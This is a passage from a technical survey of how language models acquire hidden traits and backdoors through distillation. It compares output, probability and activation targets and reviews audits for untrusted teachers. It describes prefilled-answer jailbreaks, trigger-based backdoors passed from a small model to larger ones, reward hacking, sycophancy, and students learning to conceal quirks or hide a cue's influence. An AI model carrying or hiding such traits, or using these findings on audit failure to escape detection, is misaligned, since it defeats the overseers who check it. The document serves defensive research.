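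$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_w, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_c)$$

This is sequence distillation in which the teacher and the student see different prompts. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches the residual stream instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|\,|P|}\sum_{l\in\Lambda}\sum_{t\in P}\big\lVert h^{(l)}_{\theta,t}(x_w) - h^{(l)}_{\theta_0,t}(x_c)\big\rVert^2$$

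Here $\Lambda$ contains every layer, and $P$ contains the token positions in the ending that both versions of the prompt share. Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues matched all positions.

Before training anything, the researchers checked whether matching activations could work. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B on clean prompts and pasted them into its run on the wrapped prompts. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without this change. Pasting in activations at only a single layer gave 65%.

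The teacher in these experiments is an earlier version of the student, so it has no hidden trait that the student lacks. The results can show that a language model learns different things from activation targets than from output targets, but not whether a trait passes from one model to another.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They measured how often a model resisted a wrong answer that the user suggested and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

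| Model | Resists, untrained | Resists, ACT | Resists, BCT | Jailbroken, untrained | Jailbroken, ACT | Jailbroken, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

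Training towards outputs (BCT) and training towards activations (ACT) worked about equally well against sycophancy, differing by at most 2.5 points. Against jailbreaks, BCT did better on every model, often by a wide margin. Some of that margin comes from a general increase in refusals. Gemini answered only 73% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks after BCT, compared with 95% after ACT and 98% before training. But Gemma 3 27B still answered 89% of these prompts after BCT, so over-refusal can't account for most of its 45-point gap.

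Another reason may be that the two losses apply to different tokens. BCT trains on the whole response, while ACT trains only on the end of the prompt. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the two prompts may share little more than the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens ACT against such jailbreaks. A better-controlled comparison would append the same clean response to both prompts and match the hidden states on the response too, as ordinary hidden-state distillation can.

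Training Gemini with both losses gave an average jailbreak success rate of 6.6%, close to the 5.7% from BCT alone. The activation loss had a weight of only 0.0001, so the output loss may have dominated. Other developers who add a lightly weighted activation loss to an output loss might also see little change.

### Four targets in the same transformer

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more internal targets, the attention weights and the hidden units of the MLP, which is the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately. The table shows the paper's main results. The "bias" columns show how much a misleading cue sways the model after training, divided by how much it did before, so 1 means no improvement and 0 means that the cue no longer has any effect.

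| Target | Bias on held-out questions | Bias on MMLU | Agreement with the user's views | Success on ClearHarm | Success of prefilled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% | 35% | 44% |
| Outputs (BCT) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 80% | not run | 65% |
| MLP hidden units | 0.19 | 0.10 | 84% | 37% | 0% (with BCT added) |
| Attention weights | 0.02 | 0.09 | 84% | 27% | 41% |

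The paper's summary also gives jailbreak figures for ACT, but they are identical to BCT's, and according to the detailed results, ACT wasn't run on jailbreaks.

In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, matching the residual stream removed nearly all of the measured bias, while matching outputs with BCT removed little. But BCT had clearly reduced a similar bias in most of Irpan and colleagues' models. Gautam and colleagues report tuning experiments only for the two methods they invented, so their BCT may have been undertrained. It is safer to conclude that activation targets can work at least as well as output targets against this kind of cue.

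The bias measure is also narrow. When the user stated an opinion in another format, the trained models on average still agreed with it most of the time. BCT's average agreement rate of 78% depends heavily on one model, Gemma-3-27B, which fell from 92% to 46%. On each of the other four models, ACT left less sycophancy than BCT did.

The order reverses for prefilled answers, where an attacker writes the first few words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. This is largely because the activation losses apply to the prompt. A token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so the prompt's activations are the same whether or not a prefilled answer follows. The losses are therefore close to zero from the start, and the model learns nothing about the attack from them. On Gemma-3-27B, attack success rose from 36% to 80% after ACT, but because the losses were so small, something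 other than activation matching may have caused the rise. Hidden-state distillation on a teacher's responses wouldn't have this limitation, because it matches activations on the response tokens.

Gautam and colleagues found a similar pattern when a user rejected every answer for 20 turns. By the last turn, a judge rated 62% of the untrained Gemma-3-27B's replies to everyday prompts as highly distressed. BCT reduced this to 0%, while training on the three activation targets raised it to 85–90%. Most of the long conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the activation losses had no suitable values to match. However, training on ordinary instructions also raised the figure, to 78%, so activation matching probably caused only part of the increase.

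Their experiment with personas is harder to explain by position alone, because the misleading text comes before the question. They put 32 biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure in the prompt. When the figure was a harmful one, the untrained model answered as that person 93% of the time. They then trained the model on facts about Hitler and tested it on him and 43 other figures. BCT stopped the model from adopting any of the personas. ACT reduced the average for harmful figures to 39%, but the rate ranged from 0% for Saddam Hussein to 100% for Attila. However, BCT had an advantage because its training data included the test questions with the assistant's normal answers, so the model could learn directly what to reply when asked its name.

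The experiment closest to a backdoor used only outputs. Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmful advice under a system prompt that described the harmful trait. The models behaved almost normally without that prompt but gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time with it, so the prompt worked as a trigger. BCT on at most 200 of each model's own clean responses reduced the misaligned share to nearly zero, and paraphrases of the trigger mostly stopped working too. Output training can therefore remove a triggered behaviour when the developer knows the trigger and includes it in the training data. It is unknown whether activation targets would do the same.

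### One internal direction or two

To see what each target had changed inside the model, Gautam and colleagues ran Gemma-3-4B and its four trained versions on 300 questions with misleading cues. For each method $m$ they calculated the average change in the activations:

$$\Delta^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{(m)}(x) - h^{(\text{base})}(x)\big]$$

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* used the same kind of average shift to compare students with teachers. The three activation targets had moved the model in similar directions. In layer 13, the cosine similarity between their shifts averaged about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. BCT's shift had a similarity to theirs near zero in that layer and between −0.22 and −0.45 in a later one.

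The shared direction affects behaviour. Gautam and colleagues looked at questions that the trained versions got right but the untrained model got wrong because of the cue. Copying the ACT model's residual stream at one late layer into the untrained model corrected 78% of these answers.

They conclude that output training makes a distinct correction using the same residual stream. But BCT had hardly worked on Gemma-3-4B, the model they examined. The extra probability of choosing the suggested answer on MMLU was 0.520 before training and 0.524 after. The second direction might therefore reflect unsuccessful training rather than a different solution to the problem.

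Irpan and colleagues provide better evidence, because both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in Gemma 3 4B. The activations on clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart during BCT and closer together during ACT, though the output loss hardly fell during ACT. Two students can therefore behave similarly but differ in the distance between these activations, which one of them was trained to reduce.

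### When the clean behaviour is already bad

Irpan and colleagues tried to train only on prompts where the model already behaved well. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately made models misaligned, then applied the same two methods. The table shows the average change in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs each.

| Behaviour | ACT | BCT |
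|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on spurious correlations | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking but made sycophancy worse on average. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, and BCT in 7. Africa and Mani point out that their sycophantic models often behaved badly on clean prompts too, so the training target contained the fault, as did the features of uncleaned image classifiers.

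The difference between 18.8 and 10.0 may not mean much, because results varied greatly between runs. The difference on spurious correlations may not mean much either, because training towards the two targets had opposite effects but neither effect was consistent. Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency reinforces stable behaviours and weakens unstable ones. Most of their evidence for this comes from other consistency methods, which train on text the model has generated.

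Output training can also hide a cue's influence without removing it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B with BCT. On questions where a cue still changed the answer, the models mentioned the cue in their reasoning less often than before training. The clean response never mentions a cue, so training the model to copy it word for word discourages the model from mentioning one. Imran and colleagues argue that ACT carries the same risk, because it also constrains much more than the final answer, but they didn't test it. Their own method bases the reward only on how often the model's answers follow the cue, and it mostly avoided the problem.

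### A backdoor passed from a small model to a large one

In all these experiments the model copies itself. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, used separate teachers and students, and the teacher did have a known backdoor. They wanted to help an attacker who can afford to train only a small part of a large model. They gave a backdoor to a small BERT model and distilled it into larger language models through LoRA adapters. The student's loss has three parts:

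$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \beta\,\lVert z_S - z_T\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert h_S - h_T\rVert^2$$

The first part of the loss is the cross-entropy on the correct labels, the second matches the logits $z$, and the third matches the final hidden states $h$. An extra linear layer in the teacher gives its hidden states the same width as the student's. Zhao and colleagues then removed parts to see which ones mattered. The table gives the attack success rate for an OPT student on three text classification tasks.

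| Loss | SST-2 (film reviews) | CR (product reviews) | AG's News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.7% | 28.1% | 73.1% |
| Labels and hidden states | 14.1% | 27.9% | 70.6% |
| Labels and logits | 72.3% | 34.1% | 92.1% |
| All three | 94.9% | 98.8% | 94.1% |

Training on hidden states and labels, without the logits, gave no higher attack success than training on labels alone. Adding hidden states to the logits raised attack success by 23 points on film reviews and 65 on product reviews, but by only 2 on news, where it was already near its maximum with the logits. This is the most direct evidence that an activation target can help a backdoor pass between language models.

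The distillation data were poisoned, so this result isn't evidence about a hidden disposition. Some of the texts the students trained on contained the trigger, always with their correct label, which was also the label the attacker wanted. On news topics, the labels alone gave the students most of the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues show how strongly poisoned data can shape what a student learns. Their Gemma teachers responded to a trigger anywhere in the prompt, but students trained on prompts with the trigger at the end responded to it only there, and so did students trained without a teacher.

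It is unclear why hidden states helped only in combination with logits. Perhaps the logit loss trained the student's output layer to use the features the student had copied. The weights on the loss's three terms may also have suited the full loss better than the reduced versions. Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison with one student and one type of trigger, and give no error bars.

The gain would probably be smaller in a model that generates text and learns from full probabilities. SST-2 and CR have only two classes, so the logits carry very little information about the final hidden state, as in the image classifiers. Zhao and colleagues' complete method did raise attack success on a mathematical reasoning task to 99%, from 61% with ordinary LoRA training on the poisoned data, but they didn't measure how much of that increase came from hidden states.

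### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared distillation through hidden states with distillation through outputs, under matched conditions, for a language model with a known hidden trait. Recent work on hidden traits has mostly distilled through text or logits. The four routes that Mansurov and colleagues compared all used text or logits, as did a larger experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026).

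In that experiment, a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher learned a numerical prediction task from 50,000 examples and then wrote continuations of three-word sequences. A filter removed digits and words connected with the task. A student with the same base model acquired some of the teacher's ability when trained on the teacher's probabilities, but one trained with the same settings on the text alone acquired none. Training on probabilities instead of text also made a large difference for backdoors.

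The nearest exception is Li and colleagues' teacher model with a preference for cats. The preference transferred almost completely through both the teacher's text and its last hidden state, so neither target could show a clear advantage over the other.

Africa and Mani tried to include subliminal learning among their types of misaligned model, but dropped it because they couldn't produce the effect reliably across models and datasets. A matched test of output and activation distillation would need a trait that training on outputs transfers reliably but only partly, so that training on hidden states could transfer more of it.

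## What to audit for each kind of target

Until someone runs that comparison, a developer with an untrusted teacher has to choose audits on incomplete evidence. Finding a problem takes the fewest resources before the student is trained. Madl found that whether this is possible depends on which part of the student the trait passes through.

### Predicting transfer before training

Madl's coverage test compares the direction of the student's first update with that of the teacher's weight change. An auditor can calculate it from the teacher's weights before and after the change and a single gradient of the distillation loss. In the digit experiment, coverage closely tracked the students' accuracy. For noise made up of fine detail, a formula fitted to earlier runs predicted an accuracy of 81.5% from the noise's coverage, and the student reached 82.5%. Madl had expected this noise to transfer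 little, because digits are smooth shapes.

Coverage is much less reliable in language models, where a preference for a single token can pass between different base models even when the loss excludes that token. In one of Madl's comparisons, students with a separately trained base had coverage of 0.07, against 0.29 for students with the teacher's base. They acquired the preference at least as strongly, so an auditor would have been wrong to take the low score as a sign of safety.

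Madl also used coverage to predict which of 50 tokens would transfer. The AUC was 0.94 in Pythia-1B but 0.49 in a small Qwen model. (The AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Sycophancy was harder still. Madl's teacher agreed with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. Students trained on its probabilities for prompts containing such claims, with words like "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" left out of the loss. They still acquired about 0.63 of the teacher's effect, measured as the rise in agreement with false claims minus the rise for true ones. Most of this passed through the network's body (everything below the output head). Training only the body transferred 0.66 of the effect, and training only the head at most 0.21.

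Four kinds of audit failed on behaviours carried by the body, which also included a harmless stand-in for a backdoor:

- Coverage was slightly positive but hardly varied, so it gave no usable threshold.
- A scan of the finished student showed that something had changed, but editing the tokens it flagged left the sycophancy intact.
- An attempt to elicit the backdoor without its trigger failed.
- So did an attempt to block hidden traits without knowing what they were.

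The evidence comes from testing about 20 facts on models with at most 4 billion parameters. The prompts also contained claims to agree with, so the transfer didn't happen through unrelated data.

Madl tested only output targets. Activation targets train the body directly, so anything they pass on that output targets don't is more likely to resemble the sycophancy than the favourite token. This is an inference, and it is discouraging because the audits worked worst on the body.

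### Text

A developer who distils from text can at least read everything the student will copy. Filtering out answers that openly show a trait is easy, but it often doesn't prevent transfer. Prasanna and colleagues removed every training answer in which a grader saw the teacher's quirk, and the students' confession rates hardly changed. They also recount work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits, and even backdoors, survived both filtering and paraphrasing.

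Asking a language model to spot suspicious text works badly even when the auditor knows what to look for. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, and Amram removed any answers that looked harmful or unusual. Given 30 of the remaining answers, GPT-4.1 tried to tell them apart from an ordinary model's answers and scored an AUC of 0.48, where 0.5 is chance. The model that wrote them scored 0.36.

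A base model, which has only learned to predict text, did much better. Amram put a description of the assistant before each answer $x$ and compared the answer's probability under two descriptions:

$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{secretly harmful}) - \log P(x \mid \text{ordinary})$$

This difference gave an AUC of 0.94 when summed over 30 answers. However, the auditor has to guess the trait well enough to describe it. The method also failed to distinguish two secret intentions in number sequences (AUC 0.52).

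Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, remove the need to guess. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, then on average no other prompt makes the teacher's text more probable under the original model. Their method, SALVE, searches for that prompt:

1. The auditor trains a soft prompt, a set of vectors that takes the place of the system prompt's words, to make the data as probable as possible.
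2. The auditor asks the model to state its system prompt in words.
3. A search builds the wording sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

The teachers preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls and wrote only numbers, yet 18 of the 20 prompts that SALVE recovered named the right animal. Seven common prompt-optimization methods never identified the animal. SALVE sometimes found the trait in data that had not changed the student's preferences, so a positive result means that the data contain a signal, which a student may or may not pick up. The theory covers only teachers with a system prompt, and a trait from fine-tuning may not correspond to any short prompt.

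Paraphrasing tries to destroy the signal without finding it. Prasanna and colleagues distilled a Qwen teacher with a favourite animal into a Llama student, using chat and mathematics data:

| Change to the data | Student names the teacher's animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Answers paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% |

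The paraphrases that removed most of the preference also removed much of what the student was supposed to learn, but repeating 1,000 examples 16 times, instead of using 16,000 examples once, reduced the preference to 2% with no loss in mathematics. Feng and colleagues had also found weaker transfer when students repeated a smaller dataset. Nobody knows whether repetition also works against complex traits.

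In the same experiment, the preference passed from Qwen to Llama, so using a different base model does not always prevent transfer. It protects much better when the data are number sequences. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen students gave malicious answers 45% of the time when the teacher was also Qwen, and less than 1% of the time when it was Llama or Gemma. A simple preference can probably affect varied chat data in more ways than it can affect number sequences.

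### Probabilities

A developer who distils from probabilities can leave suspicious tokens out of the loss. Madl tested this with ten brand names. Although the loss never included the brand the teacher favoured, the students' average probability for it on neutral prompts rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its original value.

Token entanglement explains this. A language model has many more tokens than hidden dimensions, so the rows of its output head can't all be linearly independent, and related tokens tend to have similar rows. Suppose a permitted token and a forbidden one have rows of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6. If the student moves its hidden state by 5 along the permitted token's row, that token's logit rises by 5 and the forbidden token's by 3. This multiplies the forbidden token's odds relative to an unrelated token by about 20. Permitted tokens with rows similar to the brand's can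 therefore carry the preference for the brand.

Masking therefore has to cover the neighbours too. In a single run, the student's probability for a number word fell from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03 as Madl masked its 5, 20 and 100 nearest neighbours. Masking the same number of random tokens had no effect. A public list of 403 offensive terms covered too few neighbours. Madl trained students with every single-token term on the list masked, and all five of the listed tokens tested still became at least 1,000 times as likely.

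Truncating the probabilities doesn't help much either. Students trained only on the teacher's most likely token acquired nearly as strong a preference as students trained on full probabilities (0.51 against 0.55), so entanglement is a concern for text as well.

Once the auditor knows the favoured token, the student is easy to repair. Madl removed the parts of the token's row that overlapped with its neighbours' rows, which lowered the token's probability from about 0.5 to less than 0.001. The student's top predictions on ordinary text stayed the same, and a random edit of equal size had no effect. But masking and editing both work on tokens, and a behaviour may not depend on any particular token. Masking the neighbours of the agreement words reduced sycophancy only from 0.63 to 0.59.

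Backdoors need separate tests, because Mansurov and colleagues found that logits passed on backdoors that text from the same teachers mostly didn't. Paraphrasing probably protects less with logits than with text, because the teacher has to score the new wording and its scores can carry the trait. Askin and colleagues' teachers passed on misalignment this way, by scoring human-written solutions.

### Activations

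Activations have no readable content to filter or mask, and checking the text that accompanies them doesn't establish that they are safe. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studied language-model agents that each send a coordinator a short written statement along with their stored internal state. When an attacker altered the hidden states but left the statements plausible, checking the statements didn't reveal the attack. A check for unusually large values detected crude changes but not alterations that kept the usual size, which reduced the coordinator's accuracy to about a quarter of its normal level.

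Brito and Baquero used digital signatures to protect messages in transit between running models. Their system accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 altered ones. Applying this result to training targets is an inference, but a developer who stores a teacher's activations, or gets them from someone else, could sign them in the same way. A signature shows only where the activations came from, so a backdoored teacher's activations would pass the check. The developer also has to know who trained the teacher and on what data.

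Probes are the most familiar way to examine activations directly. An auditor needs labelled examples to train a probe, so can't use one to look for an unknown trait. The probe's reading may also fail to predict behaviour. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, trained Qwen students on a panda-loving teacher's number sequences and then compressed their weights from 16 bits to 4. One compression method raised the students' probability of naming the panda from about 55% to 64%, and another lowered it to 29%. Both methods preserved over 99% of the weight change that had created the preference.

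An auditor who has a clean version of the teacher, such as its original base model, doesn't need labels. According to Masud and Shefa, the Activation Difference Lens compares two models' activations on unrelated text to find out what a model learned from fine-tuning.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, used a similar difference to predict transfer. They measured how a trait prompt changed the teacher's activations just before it wrote its answer. They then added 0.3 times this change to the untrained student's activations and recorded which traits became more likely. In twelve experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, these predictions correlated at 0.35 to 0.81 with what the students later learned. Comparing the teachers' output probabilities predicted transfer less well in every experiment. The students copied text or probabilities and shared the teacher's base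 model. The method should work at least as well for students that copy activations, because the target then includes the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this.

An auditor can also translate activations into words using natural language autoencoders. Prasanna and colleagues applied these to teachers while the teachers answered questions about their quirks. The descriptions identified the quirk 32–41% of the time for one group of teachers but only 5–6% for another, which had learned to deny their quirks through a different training method. SALVE might also be adapted to fit a prompt that makes the clean model reproduce the teacher's hidden states. The auditor would then ask the clean model to state that prompt.

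All these comparisons depend on the choice of layers and inputs. The auditor should cover every layer that the student will match, since a backdoor in image classifiers largely survived when the defender altered only the last one. The distillation prompts are the most important inputs, because only their activations enter the loss. If the teacher's matched activations and outputs were identical to a clean model's on all those prompts, they would give the student nothing trait-specific to copy. In practice any fine-tuning leaves some difference, so the auditor has to judge whether it is harmless.

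An auditor who finds a suspicious direction can remove it from the target. If $d$ is a unit vector along that direction and $h_0$ is the clean model's hidden state, the student can match

$$h_T' = h_T - d\,d^\top(h_T - h_0)$$

which replaces the teacher's component along $d$ with the clean model's. The formula requires the two models to use the same coordinates, as a teacher and its base model roughly do. It also means running both models on every prompt. Two results suggest that the edit could work. Blank and colleagues almost stopped transfer through text by removing the trait vector from the teacher, and altered features protected image students from a backdoor. But neither experiment used a language model that copies hidden states. If the student also copies the teacher's outputs, the developer would have to correct those too, or the trait could pass through them.

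The simplest option is not to match activations at all, which may cost very little if the student starts from random weights.

### Testing the finished student

An auditor can compare a student with its base model after training, whatever the student copied. Because any distillation changes a model somewhat, the auditor also needs students of a clean teacher for comparison, as in the image experiments. Madl trained 30 such students and recorded how much the most elevated token had risen in each. A student was suspect if its most elevated token had risen more than those of nearly all the clean students. This scan detected masked token preferences with an AUC of 0.999. Training the clean students uses the most resources.

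Testing only for the suspected trait isn't enough. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how much the student's preference for each of 30 possible answers changed. In 75.3% of evaluations, the preference for some other answer rose more than the preference for the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that prefers emerald can produce a student whose preference for green rises more than its preference for emerald.

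When and how the auditor tests the student also matters. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked students throughout training and saw some preferences appear and then fade, so testing only the final model can miss them. The auditor should also test the student under its training prompt, where preferences are often strongest, and at the precision the developer will deploy. Masud and Shefa's 16-bit measurements would have been too high for the compressed students in some cases and too low in others.

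Backdoors are the hardest to find, and data that looks like noise can carry them. The teacher in *Beyond Owls* answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student with the same base model trained on 4.5 million rows of the teacher's number sequences as text. The student then answered in French on up to 17.0% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training, and on none of the prompts with male names or no name. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, students trained on the text of 3,000 number sequences acquired no measurable backdoor, so the amount of data may explain the difference.

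Standard safety tests can give false reassurance because a student with a backdoor may refuse harmful requests more reliably than before when the trigger is absent. Blind searches can also give false reassurance. Madl optimized a soft prompt to make students comply with restricted requests. Early in the search, the backdoored Gemma student looked the safest, complying 31% of the time compared with 78% for the clean students. In a Qwen model, the backdoored student looked the same as the clean ones.

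Searching over possible triggers, which Madl didn't do, might work better. De Muri and colleagues found that their attack works best when the attacker has some idea of the distillation data, and that knowing the general domain can be enough. The auditor has the data and could try unusual combinations of its more common words as triggers, then compare the results with those from clean students. This would not find a rare string that never occurs in the data, but output distillation seems less likely to pass on that kind of backdoor.

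### Recovering a trait that nobody has named

A teacher that imposes a trait on everything it writes should change its students in much the same way whatever the task. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, use this to find the trait without any labels. They fine-tuned one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher. Each run gives a weight change, and together the changes have a mean $\bar\Delta$ and a covariance matrix $S$. The estimated direction of the trait is

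$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

Dividing the average weight change by its variance favours small, consistent changes over large, variable ones. Suppose the average change is 1 along the trait and 3 along some skill, with variances of 0.01 and 4 and no correlation between them. The average points mostly towards the skill, but dividing by the variances gives 100 and 0.75, so the estimate points almost exactly towards the trait.

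Egan and colleagues used ten tasks, including number sequences, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. In the cases they describe in detail, which used teachers with a preference for owls or butterflies, this eliminated the student's preference without hurting its performance on the task.

Pushing the weights several times further in the same direction made the student begin to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. An auditor would notice this even without thinking to test for owls. But an edit this large reverses the trait's component rather than increasing it, so the direction may represent the animal as a topic more than a liking for it.

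The method requires several datasets from one teacher and a separate training run on each. It always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so the auditor has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA and on students trained on text. They did not test backdoors, which may not change the student consistently across datasets. The method should also apply to students trained on activations if the trait shifts the teacher's hidden states on every task.

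### Limiting drift during training

A developer who knows which trait to worry about can restrain it while the student trains. Liu and colleagues calculate a number $c$ that measures how far the student's probabilities for a fixed set of answers have moved towards the trait. They add a penalty whenever $c$ leaves a narrow range from $a$ to $b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} + \mu\big[\max(0,\,c-b)^2 + \max(0,\,a-c)^2\big]$$

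In Qwen students of a misaligned teacher, this reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with no loss of accuracy on the training task. For animal preferences in Llama, accuracy fell by about four percentage points. In Qwen, a general penalty on all changes in the output probabilities lowered accuracy by roughly 12 points when it reduced malicious answers by the same amount.

Yanagisawa and colleagues' method, liminal training, doesn't require knowing the trait. It limits changes in the student's outputs early in training. This did little to stop transfer in the digit experiment, but it worked much better in five language models. With number sequences, the average rise in the probability of the teacher's animal fell from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points, and with mathematical reasoning it fell from 3.32 to 0.85. Students kept most of their gain in mathematics, at 22.2 points instead of 23.0.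 Gemma was less protected, and its rise with reasoning data was still 4.14 points. Freezing layers and paraphrasing prompts worked less consistently.

Song and Zheng report that clipping the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities in on-policy distillation delayed the transfer of a backdoor in some Qwen models, but didn't reliably prevent it as training continued.

All these limits apply to outputs. A student that copies hidden states might stay within them on the test prompts while its hidden layers become more like the teacher's. A developer could instead penalize drift along suspect directions in the hidden states, but this would conflict with the distillation loss unless those directions were also removed from the target.

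### Distillation as an audit

Hidden transfer can also help an auditor. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, student models confessed to hidden quirks more often than their teachers, even without direct questioning. The confession rate was 4% for teachers and 16% for students with an ordinary system prompt, and 7% and 40% with one that included a request for honesty.

The judge behind these figures already knew each quirk, but a real auditor would not. Prasanna and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three answers to direct questions and asked it to identify the quirk without a list of candidates. It identified at least the topic in 78% of trials with students and 38% with teachers.

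Small students with a different base model confessed less often than the teachers, so Prasanna and colleagues suggest distilling a suspect model into its own earlier checkpoint. The method also did poorly on the group of teachers whose quirks the natural language autoencoders rarely named. Their students confessed only 7% of the time on average, up from 0.3% for the teachers. In some runs confessions rose and then fell, apparently because the student learned the quirk before it learned to conceal it, so an auditor should question every saved checkpoint.

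Activation targets might strengthen this audit, since here the auditor wants the trait to transfer. They might equally speed up the transfer of concealment.

The table summarizes the evidence for each target. "Tested" means researchers have tried the audit on language models distilled from that target, and "inferred" means the entry follows from the mechanism or from related experiments.

| Audit or defence | Text | Probabilities | Activations |
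|---|---|---|---|
| Filter visible content | Tested: misses many traits | Tested: masking a token doesn't remove a preference for it | Inferred: nothing readable to filter |
| Recover the teacher's prompt | Tested: 18 of 20 for prompted teachers | Inferred: should work | Inferred: possible by fitting hidden states |
| Paraphrase | Tested: preference falls from 34% to 5–22% | Inferred: little protection | Inferred: little protection |
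| Use a different base model | Tested: strong for numbers, weaker for chat | Tested: reduces complex quirks, not token preferences | Inferred: may protect less |
| Mask a token's neighbours | Inferred: could help | Tested: works for a token, not for sycophancy | Not applicable |
| Steer the student with the teacher's activation difference | Tested: correlations of 0.35–0.80 with transfer | Tested: correlations of 0.49–0.81 | Inferred: should work at least as well |
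| Remove a suspect direction from the teacher | Tested: almost stops transfer of a known preference | Inferred: should help | Inferred: should help if it covers every matched layer |
| Scan the student for elevated tokens | Inferred: should work | Tested: AUC of 0.999 for single tokens, no usable result for sycophancy | Inferred: works only for token preferences |
| Elicit a backdoor without its trigger | Inferred: unreliable | Tested: failed in two model families | Inferred: unreliable |
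| Find a direction shared across tasks | Tested: works for animal preferences | Inferred: should work | Inferred: should work for constant traits |
| Limit drift during training | Tested: large reductions in most cases | Tested: clipping only delays a backdoor | Inferred: output limits may miss hidden changes |
| Distil the suspect and question the student | Tested: works, but less well than with probabilities | Tested: confessions rise from 22% to 65% | Inferred: could strengthen confession or concealment |
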